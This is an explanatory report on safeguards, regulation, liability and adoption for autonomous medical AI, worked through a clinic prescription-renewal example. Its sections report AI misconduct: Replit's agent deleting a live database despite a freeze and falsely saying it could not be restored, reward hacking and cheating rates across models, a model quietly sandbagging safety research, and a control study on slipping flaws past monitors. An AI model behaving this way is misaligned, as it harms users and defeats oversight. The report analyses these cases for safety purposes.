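Making actions reversible gives the clinic time to find a mistake. Suppose a faulty update affects 2% of the 200 daily requests, or four patients a day, and staff notice after five working days, when 20 patients have a wrong prescription. If the service had held each renewal for two days before sending it to the pharmacy, staff could have cancelled the last eight, leaving 12. If they had also noticed within two days, no patient would have been affected. With this delay, patients would have to ask for their tablets a little earlier, and those who had nearly run out would need a faster way to get them through a doctor.

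When the AI can't continue safely, something else has to take over. Engineers often pair a complex controller with a simpler one they trust more. The complex controller runs the system while conditions are normal, and the simple one takes over before the system reaches a state it can't recover from. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, popularised this arrangement as the Simplex architecture. It lets engineers use a component they can't fully verify, provided they can verify the simple controller and the switch.

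In the prescription service, the fallback is a doctor, who needs enough time to do the work. If the service stops for three days and one doctor can handle 40 requests a day, 480 of the 600 patients will still be waiting. A basic program could put those with the fewest tablets left at the front of the queue. Clinics that cut staff after automating a service may no longer have a fallback.

Somebody also has to notice that the service needs to stop. Casper and Mindermann want monitoring to run independently of the agent, because an agent that has gone wrong may also misreport what it is doing. They also want the stop mechanism kept out of the agent's reach. IBM researchers propose intervening in stages, using a "containment ladder" on which operators first slow an agent down, then cut it off from sensitive resources, and shut it down only in the worst cases.

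Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do harm. If the prescription agent cancels the old prescription before issuing the new one, an interruption between those steps leaves the patient with neither. Developers can avoid this by grouping the steps so that either all of them take effect or none do.

### The ten Singapore principles

The companion report groups such measures into ten principles, drawn from the practices of AI companies and from government guidance in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. It doesn't rank them on a single scale. The last column summarizes what Casper and Mindermann report about each.

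| Principle | In the prescription service | State of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent can read one record and renew only listed drugs | Among the most mature, with wide agreement and working tools |
| Traceable identity | Every renewal shows which agent issued it and on whose authority | Available on major cloud platforms, but harder for short-lived agents |
| Auditability | The agent can't alter the log of its own actions | Fairly mature |
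| Validated deployment | The service starts with a few drugs and adds more after passing tests | In use, though tests of several agents together are new |
| Adversarial resilience | Testers try to fool it with forged letters | Developing, since new attacks defeat old defences |
| Multi-agent stability | A booking agent's mistake doesn't spread to the prescribing agent | Among the newest, with many open problems |
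| Runtime assurance | A separate monitor checks that the agent still behaves as it did in tests | Tools exist, but practice is still forming |
| Interruptibility | Staff can stop the agent and cancel recent renewals | Wide agreement on stopping, while reversal is a newer aim |
| Legibility | A doctor can see why the agent renewed a drug | Well established in regulation, but explanations can be unreliable |
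| Human oversight | A doctor approves the riskiest renewals | Still developing |

The more mature principles mostly come from computer security, where engineers have long restricted what programs and users may do. Principles that depend on understanding the model, or on several agents interacting, are less developed. Legibility is one example. Regulators already require explanations from some AI systems, but research at Anthropic has found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

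Human overseers who have to approve every action begin to approve without looking, a problem clinicians also have with AI advice. Casper and Mindermann therefore favour asking for approval only when an action is risky, unusual or hard to reverse. In Anthropic's data on its own agents, experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that they are still paying attention.

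### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, a software founder limited the harm from a coding agent's mistake by restoring the database it had deleted. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

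Least privilege would have contained this failure. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, which still had permission to delete live data. If it had been able to change only a test copy, the same command would have destroyed nothing important. Requiring Lemkin to confirm any deletion might also have prevented the damage. A stop button would probably not have helped, because a deletion can finish before anyone reads what the agent is doing.

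The platform limited the damage by keeping what was needed to restore the data, though a less stubborn user might have believed the agent's false report and given up. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced an automatic separation between test and live databases, along with a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Both changes limit what the agent can do, whatever its instructions are.

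### Proofs about a model of the world

Some researchers want stronger assurance than permissions and monitoring can give. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and his co-authors, sets out the most ambitious version, which uses a model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier. The verifier checks a proof that the AI's actions will meet the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The guarantee can be a probability, such as a chance of harm below one in a million. This goes well beyond proving that a neural network gives a stable output, because it covers the effects of the AI's actions, such as what happens to a patient.

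Insulin dosing would be one of the medical tasks best suited to this approach. Researchers already have equations for how blood sugar responds to food and insulin, and since 2008 the FDA has accepted a simulator built on such equations in place of animal tests for some insulin-control algorithms. A verifier might prove that, for every simulated patient within a stated range, no dose the AI can choose has more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing dangerously low blood sugar.

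The main objection is that the model of the world may be wrong. Let b be the proven limit on the chance of harm, and m the chance that reality departs from the model in a given case. All that follows is

chance of harm ≤ b + m

With b at one in a million and m at one in 1,000, the limit is about one in 1,000, and a better proof would hardly change it. A patient might skip a meal after reporting it, or take a drug that the equations leave out. Prescription renewal would need a model that covers everything about a patient's health and behaviour that could make any of the 40 drugs dangerous, and nobody has one.

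Supporters reasonably answer that an explicit model's assumptions are written down, so critics can find the missing drug, which is much harder when the assumptions are implicit in a neural network. Developers can also make the model cautious by allowing for a wide range of patients, and can have a monitor switch to the fallback when a patient's blood sugar leaves the predicted range. These measures reduce m but do not eliminate it, because some departures become visible only after the harm.

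ARIA, the British research agency, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, the programme that Dalrymple started to develop these ideas. Its plan covers languages for writing the models and specifications, AI systems that help to produce the models and proofs, and trials in particular industries. The approach is still at the research stage, and none of the medical services that now act alone depends on such a guarantee. AI systems have become very good at writing proofs that software can check, so the proof may be easier than showing that the model matches real patients, which will still take observation and experiment.

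### When the system pursues its score

The measures so far mostly treat an AI failure as an accident. Casper and Mindermann say that their ten principles deal with agents that malfunction, are misused or are taken over. The principles don't cover an agent that works exactly as its developers built it but effectively pursues the wrong goal.

Training can produce such a goal by accident. Suppose the prescription service's developers reward its model for the share of renewals that doctors approve. The model could raise that share by checking patients more carefully, but it could earn the same reward by omitting from its summaries the facts that make doctors hesitate.

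Developers have seen this kind of reward hacking for years, and it persists in more capable models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the task. When asked, the models correctly identified this as something the user did not want, so clearer instructions alone may not solve the problem.

Cheating rates now vary widely between models. In December 2026, Gray Swan published a comparison based on 25 scenarios in which an agent could cheat. iAfrica lists rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The low rates show that developers can greatly reduce cheating, at least in tests like these.

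Gray Swan warns that small rates add up, in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If ten of the clinic's 200 daily requests gave the agent a chance to cheat, a cheating rate of 0.8% would mean one dishonest action about every 12 or 13 working days, while a rate of 62.8% would mean about six a day.

The figures also depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 11% of cases on CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. That was the lowest rate found. The next lowest model cheated in 39% of cases, and Grok in 78%. A clinic could not assume that any of these rates would apply to its own service, but both tests give it a reason to prefer some models to others.

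All five models in cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) cheated at least sometimes, and when asked afterwards they called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. UK AISI didn't prompt any model to cheat. It counted an action as cheating if it broke an explicit rule or went outside the permitted scope. UK AISI treats its counts as minimums because it used another AI model to search the records for cheating, and that model may have missed some.

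Cheating weakens the argument for layers of protection. The earlier calculation multiplied the AI's miss rate by the rule's, which assumes that the two fail independently. An agent trying to get a renewal approved may look for whatever the rule doesn't cover, as a human attacker would. If the rule rejects records in which the pregnancy field is blank, the agent could fill in the field. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may also teach models to avoid the monitors watching them.

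Research on AI control looks for ways to limit harm from a model that may be working against its safeguards. In a 2023 study, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research had GPT-4 write programs, sometimes with deliberately hidden flaws. A weaker model that they trusted more rated how suspicious each program looked, and people inspected only the few most suspicious ones. The researchers then tried to find the best strategy for getting flaws past these checks, so that the result would not depend on the model behaving well.

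Some failures involve no forbidden action that could be detected. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done poorer work on some safety research without disclosing it. A clinic could check its agent for the same problem by mixing test requests in with real ones, using the same format and questions to which the clinic already knows the right answers. The clinic should also check the agent's reports against records that the agent cannot write to. For example, if the agent reports that a patient had no side effects, the message log should show that the agent asked about them.

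## Would technical progress on the three be enough for full automation?

Suppose researchers solved the technical problems, so that the prescription service made fewer than one serious error in 100,000 requests and handled every record format, and the clinic had evidence of this. The clinic might still keep a doctor in charge because the law requires one, because no insurer will cover the system, or because patients want a person to take responsibility for the decision. Researchers and professional bodies disagree about how long such obstacles would remain after the technical problems were solved, and whether some should be permanent.

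### If AI does better alone

The most direct argument for full automation is that patients would get better care. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) predict that AI alone will outperform doctors, including doctors who use AI, at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect it to be ready for some of this work by 2030.

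They rely partly on experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. Combining people with AI improved results when the people were better at the task, but worsened them when the AI was better. If the same is true in clinics, a rule that keeps a doctor in charge of a task AI does better will injure more patients every year it stays in force.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the supporting studies. In one, OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In another, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, as the essay acknowledges. Two of its four authors, Vinod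 and Neal Khosla, also have a financial interest in the answer. Vinod has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual clinic that Neal runs.

*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* urges caution because of medicine's long experience with quality improvement, which traditionally judges care by its structure, processes and outcomes. A more accurate diagnosis improves the process of care, but patients do not always get better as a result. The Kenyan trial, for instance, found better diagnoses with AI but no clear fall in treatment failures.

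Emanuel doesn't expect good performance to be enough. He told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that regulators must decide when a system is ready, somebody must take responsibility for its mistakes, and somebody must pay for its work. He says none of these arrangements exists yet, which discourages the real-world trials that would show whether AI is good enough. Regulators are therefore waiting for evidence that is hard to collect until they act.

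### How fast institutions change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but each new drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years.

In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor noted that factories gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their factories' layout. Even with a more accurate model, a clinic that automates renewals may likewise have to change who books blood tests, who answers patients' questions and how insurers pay for the work.

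Sokol and colleagues make a similar argument about medical AI. They say that technical incompatibility keeps some accurate systems out of use, but that friction with users and wider social concerns matter more. Some of the technical problems would not show up in an accuracy score. For instance, developers sometimes assume that a test result is available as soon as a nurse takes the sample, but on a ward the model would have to wait for the laboratory's report.

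Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions as well as respect them, and they criticise people who treat every existing rule and profession as fixed. *AI as Normal Technology* also names safety as a major reason for slow adoption in high-stakes fields, so by their account, better evidence of safety should remove some of the delay. They differ from Emanuel mainly in how much delay they expect to remain.

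### Someone to answer for the decision

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard give a reason for keeping doctors that doesn't depend on AI making mistakes. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their October commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some kinds of diagnosis. But choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and this often has no single correct answer. An 85-year-old who keeps falling might reasonably want to stop a blood thinner that the guidelines recommend. Parsons and Rodman think such departures are often good medicine, and they want someone to be accountable for them.

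They add a demanding condition, that a clinician owns a decision only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision and holds a stake in its outcome". They believe that a clinician who must answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system with no such stake.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, takes a similar position. In its August 2026 framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, the AMA expects doctors' tasks to change but says patients will continue to rely on doctors for accountability "that technology alone cannot" provide. That June, AMA delegates adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker.

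*An Expanded Framework for Governing Autonomous Clinical Systems* compares AI with a medical student who scores perfectly on every exam. The student must still work under supervision for years, and will later answer to courts, licensing boards and hospital committees. Under the framework, some decisions would stay with people however capable AI becomes.

This argument is strongest when the right decision depends on what the patient wants. It is weaker for eye screening, where the system only has to find out whether the patient has a disease. It also gives little support to the review many clinics would provide. A doctor who approves 40 renewals a day without reading them can take the blame, but doesn't meet the condition Parsons and Rodman set.

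### Narrow tasks and the rules on prescribing

Other people think AI is already good enough for some narrow tasks and that the law has fallen behind. Their best argument is that patients who can't get an appointment may get no care at all without an AI service. In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, Hodges (2026) presents the shortage of clinicians as an urgent reason to develop AI that works without case-by-case review.

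Several American proposals would change the rules:

- U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), a bill also known as H.R. 238, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. Legisletter's *H.R. 238* showed the bill still in committee, with no cosponsors, in April 2026.
- Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would treat informational and autonomous AI differently, and preventive and critical conditions too. It says that regulations must not protect the economic interests of human practitioners.
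- ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, another model bill, would make autonomous AI a new class of health-care provider that states could pay.

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) explain in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* why some researchers would rather license medical AI than approve it as a device. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as devices, mostly for narrow tasks, but that process is poorly suited to a language model that can attempt almost anything. A licensed AI system could start under supervision and lose its licence if it performed badly.

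According to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, Emanuel and the physician Robert Wachter both support this approach. They disagree about where AI is heading. Wachter expects doctors aided by AI to provide the best care and AI alone to be medicine's "economy class". Both favour a licence because it lets a regulator widen or narrow what a system may do as evidence comes in.

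The claim that AI is already good enough is stronger for eye screening than for prescription renewal, where Utah's pilot had not yet ended review by October. The Cicero Institute's suspicion of professional self-interest is reasonable, but companies that sell medical AI have interests too. Regulators still need data on patient outcomes to judge the claims of both groups.

### Who is liable when the system errs

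Suppose the prescription service renews a dangerous blood-pressure drug for a pregnant patient without a doctor seeing the request, and the drug harms her baby. In the United States, she could sue the clinic for choosing or supervising the service carelessly. She could also sue the maker for supplying a defective product, although American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. A claim against an individual doctor would be harder because no doctor made the decision. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) describes liability for medical AI errors as largely unaddressed.

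A company usually can't avoid liability by blaming its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

European law is clearer about makers' liability. A revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts can presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one. As Gitau points out, the EU's AI Act requires monitoring and traceability but doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between the clinician, the hospital and the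 developer when a doctor uses an AI system to make a decision.

Some makers accept liability voluntarily. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye-screening system LumineticsCore, carries malpractice insurance and takes responsibility for the system's diagnoses when clinics use it as intended. Doctronic also bought malpractice insurance for its AI. The American Medical Association has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for its failures. That policy assumes a company can answer for an AI system's errors, which is hard to reconcile with the association's more recent opposition to autonomous decisions.

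Clinicians seem to agree that companies should carry much of the responsibility. LaRocco and colleagues described four cases in which autonomous prescribing had harmed a patient, and asked prescribers to rate how responsible each of five parties was. The prescribers blamed organisations more than individuals, but accepted more responsibility themselves when the system had referred the case to a clinician.

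LaRocco and colleagues suggest dividing liability according to why the system was uncertain. If the medical evidence supports two treatments and a doctor chooses one, the doctor should be liable for the choice. If the system had data on too few similar patients and acted anyway, the developer should be liable for not limiting it. A court could apply this rule only if the system had recorded its confidence and reasons at the time.

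### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, explains that AI in medical devices counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment, as the vast majority of such devices do. The makers have to comply with both the Act and the existing rules on devices.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each case. An exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A prescription service that renewed drugs by itself could therefore meet the oversight rule if trained staff could watch and stop it. EU data protection law may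 impose a further limit, because it gives people a right to refuse fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

Under Article 14, makers are also expected to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since planted errors misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial despite their training.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Makers must state how accurate the system is and make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance with backups. But the Act doesn't set a maximum error rate, so a clinic would still have to decide for itself whether one serious error in 6,000 requests was acceptable.

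None of these duties yet applies to high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change partly to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will check compliance. Part of the delay is therefore due to the lack of an agreed way to measure the properties the law requires.

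### Why organisations hold back

In most surveys, the main obstacle is the technology itself. When Poon and colleagues surveyed 43 US health systems in late 2024 for a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, 77% cited immature AI tools as a significant barrier, compared with 47% for financial concerns and 40% for uncertainty about regulation. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of 306 people who build or use AI agents, found that reliability was the main difficulty in development.

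People express similar worries in public discussion. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted 6,514 Reddit posts that raised concerns about AI in health care. Of these posts, 31.6% were about human oversight and about 30% were about clinical safety. Far fewer were about regulation and compliance.

These results suggest that better technology would lead to more use. But a survey only shows what is holding organisations back now. If 77% of hospitals stopped worrying about immature tools, payment or liability might be the next obstacle for many of them.

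Autonomous eye screening is a test case because the system had performed well in a trial, the FDA had authorised it and the maker accepted liability. A billing code followed in 2021. Yet in a study in *NEJM AI*, Kevin Wu and colleagues found little use of medical AI overall in US insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023. Diabetic eye disease was one of only two conditions for which AI had passed 10,000 claims, although about 38 million people in the US have diabetes. The claims don't cover every patient, and use has probably grown since, but the case still supports Kapoor and colleagues. A more accurate algorithm wouldn't remove a clinic's need to buy a camera, find staff time and see enough patients with diabetes to cover the cost.

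Doctors have taken up AI much faster where it only assists them. Southwick cites a March 2026 AMA survey in which 81% of doctors used AI in their work, about twice the share in 2023. They used it for tasks such as writing notes and finding research, which fit into a working day and leave the decisions to the doctor.

The law also sometimes forbids a service that seems to work. Kapoor and colleagues mention resistance to self-driving cars and bans on legal advice from AI. In August 2025, New York City let Waymo test its cars only with a trained person behind the wheel, because state law required one regardless of a company's safety record. Waymo already had good safety results from other cities, though they were weaker evidence about how its cars would handle New York's traffic and winters.

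The legal example is less convincing. In 2023 the start-up DoNotPay abandoned a plan to have AI coach a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece, after its founder reported threats of prosecution. The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that the company had never tested whether its "robot lawyer" performed as well as a human lawyer. So the rule against unlicensed legal practice may have kept an unproven product out of the courtroom.

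### Why Klarna hired people again

Customer service is an example of what can happen when hardly any law restricts automation. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna estimated that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents, and the average conversation took less than two minutes instead of eleven.

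In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept its AI assistant, which by late 2025 was doing the work of 853 human agents by the company's count.

Neither liability nor regulation seems to have caused the change. Average satisfaction can be high even if the assistant handles the hardest requests badly, and customers most want a person for those requests. Klarna ended up dividing the work between AI and people, much as a prescription service with good deferral would.

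The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course for a simpler reason: it had misjudged how much work would be left for people. In 2025 it announced 45 job cuts after introducing an AI voice system that it said had reduced calls. The staff union replied that calls were rising and that managers were answering phones. The bank withdrew the cuts and admitted that its assessment had been inadequate. Testing the voice system's accuracy would not have revealed the mistake.

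### Does accountability need a person in every case?

The sharpest disagreement is over what accountability requires. After an injury, a patient may want an explanation, compensation and some assurance that it won't happen again. A company could provide all three if its system kept good records, and it could correct the fault for every patient at once. Supporters of licensing can therefore argue that, although the software has no stake in the outcome, the company does, because it could lose its licence and have to pay claims.

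The company can't supply a person who thought about this patient before the decision took effect. Parsons and Rodman believe that doctors decide better when they know they will have to answer for the decision. That is partly a factual claim, and researchers could test it by comparing doctors who expect to see the patient again with doctors who don't. If the effect is small, the case for a person in every decision depends on how much patients value having one. They might care a great deal when the decision is whether to stop cancer treatment, but very little when it is whether to renew an allergy tablet.

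### Is liability a separate obstacle?

Part of the legal problem of liability comes from missing evidence. An insurer that covers the prescription service has to estimate how often it will pay. It can use the rule of three and the earlier loss of $50,000 per serious error to calculate its expected loss on each renewal if the true error rate were as high as the evidence allows.

| Renewals without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Expected loss per renewal at that rate |
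|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 83 | $600 |
| 18,000 | 1 in 6,000 | $8.33 |
| 37,500 | 1 in 12,500 | $4.00 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $0.50 |

If a service charged $4 per renewal, as Doctronic does, and had only 250 clean renewals behind it, a cautious insurer might charge far more than $4 to insure each further one. After 300,000 clean renewals, the same cover could cost well under a dollar, before the insurer's own costs. The added evidence alone could lower the price this much, even if the service were no safer and the legal rule stayed the same.

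Better evidence would not remove every difficulty. One software fault could produce hundreds of claims in the same week, which is harder to insure than the same number spread over years. Emanuel expects people to be less forgiving of a death that a machine causes, so courts might award more for it. However good the safety record, a law that requires a driver behind the wheel stays in force until legislators change it.

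Parsons and Rodman's objection would also remain, because it does not depend on the error rate.
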